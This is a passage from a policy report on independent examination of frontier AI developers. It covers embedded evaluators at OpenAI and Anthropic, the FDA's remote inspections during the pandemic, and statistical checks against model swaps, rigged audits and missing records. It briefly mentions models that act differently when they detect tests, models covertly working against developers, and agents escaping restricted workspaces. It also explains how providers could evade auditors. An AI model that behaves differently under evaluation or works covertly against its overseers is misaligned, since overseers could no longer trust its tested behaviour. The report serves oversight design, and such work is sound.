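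OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the public report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. METR says that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected some of its editing decisions. It stands by its conclusions, but a regulator with compulsory powers would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

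### The case for staying longer

Charnock and colleagues use both engagements to argue that developers should host embedded evaluators permanently. Companies constantly change their monitoring, tools and permissions, so a copy of these systems made for remote testers could soon differ from the real ones. A standing team would also know the systems and have its legal agreements in place before an incident happened. The OpenAI investigation supports this second point, since the investigators spent much of their time finding out what data they had and how OpenAI had selected it.

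Evaluators who stay inside a company may also see trade secrets unrelated to their work, and a court might order them to hand over what they learned. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court order that made the bank Capital One produce a consultant's report on a data breach. They worry that voluntary assessments expose cooperative companies to legal and reputational risks while protecting those that refuse. They think careful terms can keep these problems manageable, but a legal duty on every frontier developer would address the unfairness more directly.

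For the scope, they recommend starting with at least three areas:

- Monitoring of internal agents, including whether the monitors cover the activity that matters and whether staff follow up on alerts.
- Security controls and permissions, including whether an agent can escape from its restricted workspace or obtain access that its task doesn't require.
- Alignment, meaning whether models pursue the aims their developers intend, both during training and in later use.

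For each area, evaluators would need about as much access to internal systems, staff and documents as employees doing similar work have. The company would have to give them a specific reason for refusing any request. Charnock and colleagues know of no trial of the second area, and METR's work at Anthropic covered only part of the first.

The case for examining training is strong. Charnock and colleagues cite an analysis of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model wrote about being evaluated rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one stage of training. An evaluator who saw only the finished model could measure the final share but wouldn't know when or why it had risen. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which originated much earlier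 in development. The main model in that incident was also never meant for release, so a pre-release test might not have covered it.

An assessment can have a fixed length, a flexible length or no planned end. OpenAI's investigation had a fixed length at first and became flexible once the team found gaps in the data. Evaluators can visit whenever the developer invites them, on an agreed regular schedule, after an incident or unannounced. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where continuous access isn't yet possible, they suggest regular reviews of flexible length.

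Continuous access would make surprise checks much easier, because an evaluator already inside the company can open today's logs without notice. But a permanent team can grow too close to the company, as resident bank examiners may. A permanent team also needs staff, and METR sent one staff member to Anthropic and two to OpenAI. Unless many more organisations learn to do this work, a regulator would probably get more from regular visits to every developer than from a permanent team at one.

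Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building each assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluators would try to verify or refute. This would give a short visit a clear purpose. The approach would also need a rule allowing evaluators to pursue problems the claims don't cover, since a company is unlikely to make claims about its weakest points.

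### From pledges to contracts

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators even if its competitors did not. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Later that month, both companies signed a White House accord that included a voluntary pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

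Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly, although a group of evaluators had publicly argued against such commercial ties. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also named SecureBio as an evaluator.

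OpenAI took longer. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* on 22 September that the company had published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the dismissed employees said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and frightened employees are less likely to tell an examiner which records to request.

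On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The table lists their tasks, from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and terms reported by Mother Jones and in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Check whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff the assessors may speak to and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
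| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps | Six weeks on site; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find and fix unwanted behavior | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

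OpenAI says assessors will receive some of the resources its own researchers use, which can include source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. This is much more access than METR had in June. But HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a reposted NPR report, describes a significant restriction on Apollo. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must inform the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, added that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

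Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the program plausibly satisfies the White House accord but falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. That seems right, because an ordinary employee can talk to colleagues about work without the company arranging it. The restriction on talking to staff matters most for problems that nobody has written down. A bank examiner who gets an odd answer from a loan officer can question the person at the next desk, whereas Apollo's staff may have to ask OpenAI first.

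The OpenAI pilots were too new in early December to judge by their results. Even if Transluce's six-week pilot started when it was announced on 13 November, it would run until Christmas, and Apollo's four-month pilot will last until at least March 2027.

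## Remote assessments during the COVID-19 pandemic

Transluce's assessors can work inside OpenAI's offices but may see only what the company has approved. In 2020, by contrast, the law gave drug regulators wide access to factories, but the pandemic kept them from travelling there.

In March 2020, the FDA paused most inspections in the United States and abroad. According to its plan for catching up (FDA, 2021), it decided case by case which inspections were too important to postpone. The FDA returned to its usual level of domestic surveillance inspections in July 2021 and resumed routine foreign inspections by March 2022, with further delays in China.

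### What the FDA postponed

Between March and September 2020, the FDA made 52 domestic drug inspections, compared with about 400 in earlier years, and only three foreign ones, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA, GMP Inspections and COVID-19*. It usually made more than 600 foreign inspections between March and October, according to CIDRAP's *GAO spotlights FDA's COVID-related drug inspection backlog*. The total was lowest in fiscal year 2021 (October 2020 to September 2021), when GAO counted 365 drug inspections, down from 1,671 in fiscal year 2019, and inspections in India fell from 305 to nine.

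Most of the postponed work was routine. FDAnews' *GAO Issues New Report Warning FDA About Its COVID-19 Inspections Backlog* reports that the FDA missed more than 1,000 planned surveillance inspections in fiscal year 2020.

The FDA's inability to inspect during the pandemic seems to have delayed few applications for medical products. FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* estimated the number at 68 of the more than 13,500 the agency had received since March 2020. RAPS reports that by the end of September 2021 the FDA had carried out inspections or assessments to support decisions on 30 of the 68. The 68 are about 0.5 percent of all applications, which understates the effect because many applications don't need a new inspection.

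A single delay could still be expensive. Postponed inspections held up the approval of liso-cel, a cancer treatment from Bristol Myers Squibb. BioSpace's *FDA Lays Out Roadmap to Clear Inspection Backlog as Biomanufacturing Booms* notes that the delay also hurt investors who held rights to a payment that depended on the approval.

### Four substitutes for a visit

The FDA used four methods in place of its own visits: relying on another country's inspection, demanding records, watching an employee's shared screen, and watching live video of the plant. FDA's *Conducting Remote Regulatory Assessments* (2025) uses the term "remote regulatory assessment" for any examination of a company or its records that the agency does entirely from a distance. The term covers the last three methods but not the first. The figures in the table come from GAO.

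| Method | Who decides what the FDA sees | Can the company refuse? | Use by the FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another regulator's inspection report | The other country's inspectors | The FDA asks the regulator, not the company | Replaced about 100 FDA inspections in fiscal year 2019 and almost 200 in 2023 |
| Records request | The FDA names the records; the company finds and sends them | No | Nearly 600 in fiscal year 2021 to gather what an inspection would normally cover |
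| Screen sharing | Usually the employee at the keyboard | Yes | Counted with live video |
| Live video of the plant | The employee with the camera | Yes | Nine live evaluations in fiscal years 2021 to 2023 |

The FDA can accept reports from European regulators in place of its own inspections because it has checked that they inspect to a comparable standard. This worked best for plants in Europe. During the pandemic, the FDA also began to accept European inspections of plants in countries such as India and China, but European inspectors were also travelling little. These reports replaced about 30 FDA inspections in fiscal year 2021 and fewer than five in 2023. Plants in India and China also often make drugs for Europe and the United States on separate lines, so a European inspector may never have seen the line that supplies the United States. One regulator outside the European agreements sent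 the FDA a three-page report with too little detail to use.

### One assessment, step by step

The FDA (2025) sets out the procedure for remote assessments in a staff manual. Suppose a company has applied to sell an injectable drug made in India, and the FDA wants to check the plant without visiting it.

An FDA employee with inspection training emails the plant's top manager a letter explaining the purpose of the assessment. The manager can confirm the sender's identity in the US health department's online staff directory. The letter comes with Form 4003, which describes the records the company must provide and why the FDA wants them. The FDA normally allows 15 calendar days to provide them, or 30 if the company has to translate them.

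The FDA has more control if it asks for a summary first. It might request a list of every batch made since the last inspection and what happened to each, then pick ten batches and ask for their full records. But the plant's own staff still find and copy the files, and they could have left a failed batch off the list.

The FDA may ask the most responsible person at the plant to sign a statement that the information is accurate and reliable. If the plant says that a record doesn't exist, the FDA can ask that person to attest to this too. A signature can't reveal a missing file, but the signer will find it harder to blame a clerk later. The FDA's receipt confirms that the files arrived, but not that they are complete or accurate.

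The FDA needs a company's written consent before any live session, according to *Revision*, a trade article on the FDA's draft rules for these sessions. The FDA hosts the call on its own equipment, according to *FDA publishes Guidance for Remote Interactive Evaluations*, but a plant employee carries the camera. The FDA's staff can ask to see workers weigh ingredients, clean a machine or set up the filling line. The FDA can't punish the company if the employee won't point the camera at a particular machine, although it could if the plant stopped an inspector from photographing the same machine during a visit.

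An employee may also share a screen and search the plant's databases while the FDA watches, or the FDA can request read-only access and search them itself. The FDA generally doesn't record live sessions, though it may ask for copies of records it saw in them.

The FDA's staff normally raise problems with managers as they find them, but can wait if they suspect fraud. They may finish with a meeting and a written list of observations. If the company replies within 15 business days, the FDA generally reads the reply before deciding what to do next. It then puts the assessment in one of the three classes it uses for inspections, with "remote" added to the name, or leaves it unclassified, for example because the company withdrew from a voluntary session. If a company ignores a compulsory request for records, the FDA can use the most serious class.

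### What worked from a distance

Remote records requests were most useful for deciding where to send inspectors. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2023, the FDA sent more than 500 requests to plants it had never inspected for routine surveillance of human drugs. In more than 200 cases, the FDA learned that the plant didn't need an inspection, often because it wasn't making drugs for the American market.

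The FDA could also ask many companies the same question at once. After it found toxic methanol in hand sanitizers, it sent about 700 requests to manufacturers to check whether they were testing for contaminants. That was nearly twice the number of drug inspections it made in fiscal year 2021. It sent about 170 more requests after contaminated cough and pain syrups were linked to over 300 deaths abroad, mostly of young children. The FDA issued warning letters and import alerts to companies that didn't reply or gave inadequate answers.

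The FDA could also use records to check remotely whether a previously compliant plant had made promised repairs. It requested records from about 50 plants so that inspectors would know where to focus when they arrived.

However, representatives of all six industry groups that GAO interviewed said companies struggled to understand the FDA's remote requests for documents, and three said companies might send many documents in the hope of including the right ones. Three of the ten current and former FDA inspectors interviewed had received the wrong documents. An inspector at a plant can point to the right folder, but the remote reviews took place largely by email, so a misunderstanding could lead to several more exchanges.

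### What the camera missed

Live video was much less successful. FDA staff had to work through the night to speak to employees at plants in Asia, sometimes through interpreters. Thick walls and machinery interfered with the Wi-Fi. Even when the picture was clear, FDA staff could see only what the employee with the camera showed them. Someone could clear a corridor or send a nervous worker home before the call. A video tour of Wockhardt's plant at Waluj would probably not have shown the bag of torn records.

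Regulators elsewhere had similar experiences. GAO collected the views of seven, including the UK's medicines regulator and the European Medicines Agency, which coordinates national inspectors in the European Union. None of the seven routinely used live remote evaluations before the pandemic. All except New Zealand's introduced them during the pandemic, and those six cut back once inspectors could travel. Two regulators said video made it hard to read body language that might show stress.

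According to GAO, the UK regulator used other regulators' inspection results in most of its decisions about foreign plants, partly because it had few inspectors of its own. EU countries relied more on their own visits abroad. Both the UK and the EU reviewed records as part of live evaluations or together with another regulator's findings, and neither treated a review of records alone as a substitute for an inspection. GAO gives no counts of remote assessments, delayed approvals or problems found for the UK or European regulators.

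Remote assessments didn't save the FDA much staff time either. An assessment meant to gather the same information as an inspection took about as long, apart from travel, and mostly the same people did both. FDA officials told GAO they would rather spend those hours in the plant. All ten inspectors agreed, except in limited cases such as a new drug application from a plant with a good record. Ten people can't represent all FDA inspectors, and people who chose the job may already prefer site visits, but their reasons match those of the foreign regulators.

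### No sound comparison with later visits

To test remote assessment well, a regulator could assess a group of plants remotely, send inspectors who don't know the results to the same plants a few weeks later, and count the problems that each method found and missed. Neither GAO's report nor the FDA's June 2025 guidance contains such a comparison, and several related figures can't substitute for one.

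The share of FDA inspections that ended in the agency's most serious class rose from 13 percent in fiscal year 2019 to 30 percent in 2021, but the number of inspections in that class did not increase. During the pandemic pause in inspections, the FDA gave priority to plants where it already had a specific concern, and those are more likely to have serious problems. The higher share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that plants got worse while inspectors stayed at home.

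An FDA official quoted in Citeline's *FDA Avoided Half Of ANDA Pre-Approval Inspections During COVID* said that alternative tools had more than halved the number of inspections the agency needed to make before approving generic drugs. This figure doesn't show whether the FDA would have approved the same drugs if it had visited the plants.

The FDA's normal procedure produces some evidence about the accuracy of remote assessments. If the FDA visits a plant after a remote assessment, its inspectors have to confirm any problem the assessment found before they put it on the official list. The FDA could therefore calculate how often remote findings were wrong. It couldn't use these visits to estimate how many problems remote assessments missed, because it tends to follow up on plants whose records already looked bad. To estimate that, it would also have to visit a random sample of plants whose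 records looked fine.

### What became permanent

The FDA's power to demand drug makers' records dates from 2012, but the agency rarely used it until the pandemic. In fiscal year 2019, it used the power for ten plants in places with travel warnings. In December 2022, the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act extended the power to makers of medical devices and to sites involved in the studies behind product applications. The FDA's June 2025 guidance explained how the agency would use remote assessments outside an emergency. The guidance isn't binding, but companies are legally required to comply with the compulsory requests it describes.

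It describes two main kinds of compulsory assessment: the records requests above, and requests to food importers for proof that they have checked their foreign suppliers. Live video, screen sharing and interviews remain voluntary. The FDA won't penalize a company just for declining, but RAPS points out that refusing could delay a decision the company is waiting for. This helps explain why all nine live evaluations concerned applications for approval or emergency use, since a company with nothing pending has much less reason to agree.

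The FDA doesn't count remote assessments as inspections because, under the law, an inspection generally involves its staff physically entering a site. It therefore doesn't issue a notice of inspection or a Form 483 for a remote assessment. However, the FDA does treat its requests to food importers as inspections, even though nobody visits. RAPS reports that the FDA's guidance on using remote tools for pending drug applications excludes routine surveillance and inspections prompted by a specific concern.

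All six industry groups told GAO that a phone call or video meeting would make records reviews more efficient. But FDA officials said that adding one would turn a compulsory review into a voluntary evaluation, which the company could decline. In its budget requests for fiscal years 2023 to 2025, the FDA asked for the power to require live evaluations, but they are still voluntary under the June 2025 guidance.

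### What this means for AI developers

An AI developer's logs, code and test results are already on computers, so a remote examiner would avoid several of the FDA's difficulties, such as needing a camera and good Wi-Fi in a noisy factory. But if an engineer shares a screen and types the searches, they could apply a filter that hides half the log, and the examiner might not notice even in the same room. An examiner with their own read-only account could remove the filter, even remotely.

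For digital records, an inspector's distance from the site probably matters less than who chooses what the inspector sees. METR's investigation at OpenAI also suggests this, because the findings changed when investigators who were already on the premises received a wider set of transcripts. The evidence from the pandemic is only indirect, since nobody tested whether the FDA would have found more if it had controlled the camera.

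An AI regulator could first ask every company the law might cover for records of its computing use and revenue, then spend its examiners' time on the companies it does cover. The law should require companies to answer live questions and share their screens as well as provide records, so that an examiner still has legal authority when she calls a company for an explanation.

Examiners would still need to visit to watch staff at their everyday work, and an engineer is less likely to mention an unrecorded problem on a video call with his manager on the line. But the whole team doesn't need to travel. The FDA and foreign regulators have been trying joint inspections in which one country's inspectors visit the plant while others connect remotely. An AI agency could send two people to the developer's office and have its specialists in cybersecurity or biology join from elsewhere. Two of the foreign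 regulators GAO interviewed were interested in collecting the records first, interviewing staff by video, and then making a short visit to check whatever is still in doubt.

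## Testing a model on the developer's machines

An examiner with her own read-only account can run searches without an employee's help, but the developer's staff still run the computers. When she tests a model there, their software passes her questions to a model and returns the answers, and she can't see which model replied. The best-known precedent for a company cheating on a regulator's test is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars carried software that detected official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only during them.

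Misleading results can also have innocent causes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), a study of companies that sell access to language models, notes that a provider under heavy load may send requests to a different version of the model. The examiner can reject a result without proving intent, so the checks below are meant for accidents as well as fraud.

| What goes wrong | A possible innocent cause | Check | What the check can miss |
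|---|---|---|---|
| A different model answers | A busy server passes requests to a spare version | A hash of the weights, deposited before the examination; statistical comparison with the public model | The server may load the right file and send the questions elsewhere |
| The developer picked the version most likely to pass | Teams normally keep the best of several versions | A selection plan, filed before training ends | A plan so vague that any choice fits it |
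| The examiner's requests get special treatment | Test accounts have stricter filters | The same prompts sent through ordinary customer accounts | The prompts may give the examiner away |
| The test setup differs from the live product | Engineers built the test system months ago | Comparison of settings; typical customer requests run on both | Settings that nobody listed |
| The developer sees the test questions | Servers store all requests by default | A ban on storing them; fresh questions each time | Software can still read each question as it arrives |
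| Someone alters the results | A script discards failed runs as errors | The examiner's own log; repeat runs under observation | Changes made before an answer reaches her |
| Records are missing | The retention period ran out | A sample drawn from an index the developer did not prepare | Events that are missing from the index too |

### Before the first question

The agency should ask for a hash of the weights well before the session. The developer names the version its safety claim covers, runs a standard hashing program over the files and sends the agency the result. On the day of the test, the examiner watches staff compute the hash again from the files that the test server is about to load, and the two hashes should match. Hashing two terabytes at 500 megabytes a second takes a little over an hour.

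A hash mismatch doesn't prove fraud. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost the same. The developer should therefore deposit a hash for each version that customers receive.

A matching hash doesn't prove much about the answers either. A dishonest administrator could make the program print the expected hash, or load the right file and send the questions to another server. The examiner can make the hash harder to fake by bringing her own copy of the hashing program. To rule out the use of another server, she would need something like hardware that can prove which program ran.

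The hash also can't show how the developer chose that model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes two ways to prepare a model for an audit. In hard manipulation, the developer edits the numbers inside a trained model. An auditor who can only send queries won't notice this, but one with the training data and code will find the edits in the code. In soft manipulation, the developer searches through many models and presents the one that does best. This can escape most audits, because an auditor who retrains the chosen model with the same code and data will find nothing wrong. Developers are also less likely to be punished for either kind of manipulation than for inventing outputs, because they can call it "post-processing" or "model search".

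Few companies could afford to train a frontier model many times, but a developer can cheaply make dozens of variants in the last stage of training. Choosing among them is normal engineering, but it becomes a problem for the examiner if the team chose the variant that scored best on the safety test she plans to use. *Adversarial Multiplicity* suggests that developers register their search plan in advance, so that an auditor with the code and data can check whether the disclosed model came from that plan. An agency would have to require this before the last stage of training, long before the examination. If it hasn't, the examiner can still ask how many variants the team tested and request all their scores.

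The examiner should also get the settings of the live product and the test system in writing, including the standing instructions, filters, tools and maximum reply length. She can then send the same 500 typical customer requests to each. If the live product refuses 4 percent and the test system refuses 12 percent, the difference is too large to be due to chance, and the developer has to find the cause before the examination continues. Even identical settings don't guarantee identical behavior, because some models respond differently when they detect a test.

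### Comparing the examined model with the public one

To check whether the developer treats examiners differently, the agency can open customer accounts that don't carry its name. The examiner sends the same prompts through these accounts and the examination channel during the same hours, so that an update to the product affects both sets of answers. She will need legal authority to do this, because the developer's terms may forbid accounts under another name. The developer may also suspend an account used to ask repeatedly about cyberattacks.

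Customer accounts work only for a released model with its normal safeguards on. If the examiner needs to test a version without safeguards, she can first compare the version with safeguards to the public product, then ask staff to switch the safeguards off. She would still have to trust that the version without safeguards was the same model.

A dishonest provider can recognise an examiner by her questions as well as her account. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes how a provider could detect well-known test questions and use the advertised model only for those. The examiner should therefore write new prompts and scatter them among everyday requests. The paper also describes how a provider could randomly mix answers from two models to make the substitution harder to detect.

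Comparing the answers takes statistics, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with a difficult version of the problem, in which a provider secretly answers only some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor collects 200 replies and runs her own copy of the advertised model over each one to see how surprising its words are. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Each reply gets the score

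z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the average surprisal the model would produce at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprisal. A score near zero is typical of the advertised model. A score above 3 means that the reply contains words the model would rarely choose.

Honest providers can also produce unusual scores, because they choose different temperatures (the setting for how randomly the software picks tokens) and may penalise repetition. These choices shift all the replies together, whereas a substitute model produces individual replies that look odd. API-TAIL therefore finds the one temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero and counts the replies that still score above 3. To set the limit for that count, the auditor simulates 16 to 19 honest setups on her own machine and takes the highest limit that any of them needs to keep false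 alarms at 5 percent.

API-TAIL raised false alarms in at most 6.9 percent of audits of 26 honest services that offered two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-31B. To measure how often it caught cheating, the researchers mixed replies from other models into those of the advertised one. The table gives some of the detection rates for audits of 200 requests. Short replies had at most 30 tokens. Longer ones had up to 400 and used the provider's default settings.

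| Advertised model and substitute | Replies | 5% of requests swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the previous Qwen from an outside provider | Short | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| The same pair | Longer | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, replaced by the previous Qwen from the developer's own platform | Longer | 0% | 0% | 7% |
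| Gemma-4-31B, replaced by a cheaper Gemma | Short | 29% | 89% | 100% |
| The same pair | Longer | 95% | 100% | 100% |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one chip, so an agency could run audits every day. Doubling the requests from 200 to 400 raised the detection rate for the second row from 33 to 62 percent at a 10 percent swap. Even with 400 requests, API-TAIL never caught the previous Qwen from the developer's own platform at that swap rate. It often caught the same model from another provider, so the way a company serves a model can apparently hide a swap.

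A regulator's main worry is that a company will deceive an examiner by giving her a better-behaved model, rather than a cheaper one as in these tests. The easiest to prepare would be the public model with some extra safety training. Such a similar model could be hard to detect, as the older Qwen was. But the company would probably use it for all her requests, which should make it easier to detect than the swaps of up to 25 percent in these experiments.

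API-TAIL also needs the weights of the advertised model, and a regulator examining a closed model usually won't have them. The developer could score the replies and send her the probabilities, but she would then be relying on the machines she is trying to check. She should at least ask for the probabilities of every possible token. When the researchers used only the 20 most likely tokens, the detection rate on longer replies fell by 62 percentage points.

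Another method, MET, compares two sets of replies, so an auditor with a trustworthy set of genuine replies could use it without the weights. After the researchers adjusted it to allow for the same honest variation, it detected none of the 10 percent swaps in the short-reply tests. TokenRhythm compared its own method with its own adaptations of rival methods, so independent researchers should repeat the comparison. For now, an examiner who has the text but not the weights or probabilities has little chance of proving a small swap.

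When cheating is rare, even a good test can flag more honest services than dishonest ones. Suppose an agency audits 100 services, five of which swap models, using a test that catches 69 percent of swaps and wrongly flags 6.9 percent of honest services. It would flag three or four of the dishonest services and six or seven honest ones. Repeating the test may not help, because an honest service with unusual settings could fail again for the same reason. A positive result is a good reason to demand the server's records but not enough for a fine.

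### When the developer knows the questions

A developer that has seen the questions can mislead an examiner by editing the model's answers, without using a second model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes a platform that receives an auditor's whole list of questions, works out its real answers and then sends back a different set. An examiner can make this harder by sending the questions one at a time, so that the developer has to answer each one before seeing the next. The examiner can then also choose each question based on the previous answer.

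A provider may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates the minimum for a fairness audit. Suppose a model screens loan applications, and the auditor allows a gap of at most 10 percentage points between the approval rates of two groups. She sends 500 applications from each group, and the true gap is 15 points. The provider can pass by flipping 25 of the 1,000 answers. If one group has only 100 applications, five flips are enough, because each one moves that group's approval rate by a full point.

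The same paper includes canaries, which are check questions planted in the auditor's set. An examiner could make her own by using customer accounts to find questions the public model always answers the same way and recording the answers. If 100 of her 1,000 questions are canaries and the provider flips 25 answers without knowing which questions are canaries, she has a 93 percent chance of catching at least one flip. With only five flips, her chance falls to 41 percent. A legitimate update to the model could also change an answer, so she should collect the canary answers shortly before the test.

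*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* proposes that the auditor check whether a model's answers are plausible given what she already knows. An examiner might compare them with results from similar models or from the developer's earlier tests. This would expose a clumsy forgery, but a careful developer could keep its false answers within the expected range. The check could also flag genuine answers from an unusual model.

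Access to a model's raw scores and activations can also help, as Goyal and colleagues found when they used probes to look for responses that belonged to a different input. But they trained those probes on about 1,050 small models for which they knew exactly which responses were false. No regulator has a comparable collection of frontier models, so examiners cannot use this method yet, though the result is a reason to ask for deeper access.

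It would be better if the developer never kept the questions. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' tests without permission, according to a comparison of company practices by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. Google DeepMind and xAI told the institute that they neither log nor keep this material. Anthropic described a no-retention setting for outside evaluators, and OpenAI offered one on request where technically feasible.

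These are the companies' own statements about their practices in 2025, and an outside evaluator can't easily confirm that nobody kept a copy. The examiner should therefore assume the developer knows every question she has already used. At the next examination she can mix old questions with new ones of similar difficulty. If the new model does much better on the old questions, the developer may have trained it on them.

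### Altered results

The examiner needs her own log, whatever the developer stores. It should hold every prompt and complete reply, with the time and settings, on a machine that belongs to the agency. At the end of each day she can give the developer a hash of the log, so that neither side can change its version later without the other noticing. The log shows only what reached her, so if the developer's software altered a reply on the way, the log will contain the altered version.

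An examiner's full log is most useful when someone else writes the report, because she can check whether the report left out her worst findings. Google DeepMind, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that its outside testers handed over their raw data and analyses. The company's own experts then rated how harmful the model's outputs were and wrote the reports.

The examiner can pick at random some of the tests that the developer ran before she arrived, and watch staff run them again. She should see the command, the settings and the name of the model on screen, and follow the output from the server to the final table. Small differences between the original and repeat results are normal. If a model gave harmful answers to 2 percent of 500 prompts in the original test and 3 percent in the repeat, chance could easily explain the difference. A rise from 2 to 5 percent would happen by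 chance only about one time in a hundred, so the developer should have to explain it. Watching a repeat run can't show that the original was honest, though, because staff may behave better with an examiner in the room.

The examiner can also check stored records, such as the logs of internal AI agents, by drawing a random sample. If a share p of the records is false, the chance that n random records include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. To make that chance 95 percent, she needs

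n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record, an inspector needs to check 299 randomly chosen records if 1 percent are false, or 2,995 if 0.1 percent are false. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so checking 299 works about as well for a million records as for a hundred thousand.

The calculation assumes that the examiner will recognise a false record when she reads it. If she would recognise only half of them, she needs 598 records instead of 299. It also assumes that false records are fairly common, but a developer hiding a single incident might alter only ten entries in a million. A random sample of 2,995 would have about a 3 percent chance of including any of the ten. The examiner should therefore add records she has reason to suspect, such as those from the hours around a known incident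 or those edited long after they were created.

### Missing records

An examiner cannot discover what a developer withheld by sampling the records it handed over. Suppose a developer has 10,000 incident reports and withholds the worst 200. The examiner could read the other 9,800, find them all genuine, and grow more confident in the collection without learning that it is incomplete.

To find missing records, an inspector has to start from someone else's list of events, such as a cloud provider's bills or customers' complaints. She draws entries from that list and asks the developer for the matching records. If 1 percent of the listed events have no record, checking 299 entries gives her a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. The outside investigators at OpenAI used a similar method with messages from the agents' board.

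Outside lists also have gaps. A cloud provider's bill doesn't cover chips the developer owns, and it can show how long a test ran but not its results. The examiner may need several lists. A missing record can have an ordinary explanation, so she should ask for the retention rule that applied at the time and check whether staff followed it for similar records.

### The New York Times inspection

Lawyers for several newspapers have already had to search a frontier developer's data on machines that the developer supplied. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train ChatGPT, and the Daily News and other papers brought similar cases. The newspapers wanted to know which of their articles were in the training data, but OpenAI said it couldn't easily identify them and invited the newspapers to search for themselves.

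In a joint letter that The New York Times and Daily News filed with the court in November 2024, OpenAI said it had put hundreds of terabytes of text in a storage system for the newspapers and their fellow plaintiffs. By OpenAI's account, it had also built a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) powerful enough to search the text, and installed hundreds of software tools at the plaintiffs' request. The data had been available since June, but the two sides didn't agree on the rules for the inspection until October.

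The newspapers counted nearly a dozen interruptions to the search in the first week. They said that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software and had shut down searches in progress. OpenAI replied that the newspapers' consultants had overloaded the storage system with badly written searches, and that the interruptions stopped once the consultants managed the load better. By then the newspapers had spent 27 person-days on the search and had found millions of their works. They asked the judge to order OpenAI to identify the rest.

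On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines. Dataconomy (2024) reports that OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names, so the newspapers couldn't use the results to trace where their articles appeared. *NYT To OpenAI* (Karpan, 2024) puts the loss at a week's worth of results. The newspapers' lawyers told the judge they had "no reason to believe" the erasure was intentional, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*.

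OpenAI denies destroying anything. Its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the Times had asked it to change one machine's setup. The change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, which OpenAI says the newspapers were wrongly using to store their searches. According to OpenAI, the newspapers lost no actual data and only had to run the searches again.

Whichever account is right, the newspapers lost work because they kept it on a machine that OpenAI's staff could change. An examiner should copy her results and search programs every evening to storage that only the agency controls. If the developer objects to the results leaving the building, the agency could keep an encrypted drive in a locked room on the premises. Both sides should approve any change to the machine in writing, and the examiner should make a backup first.

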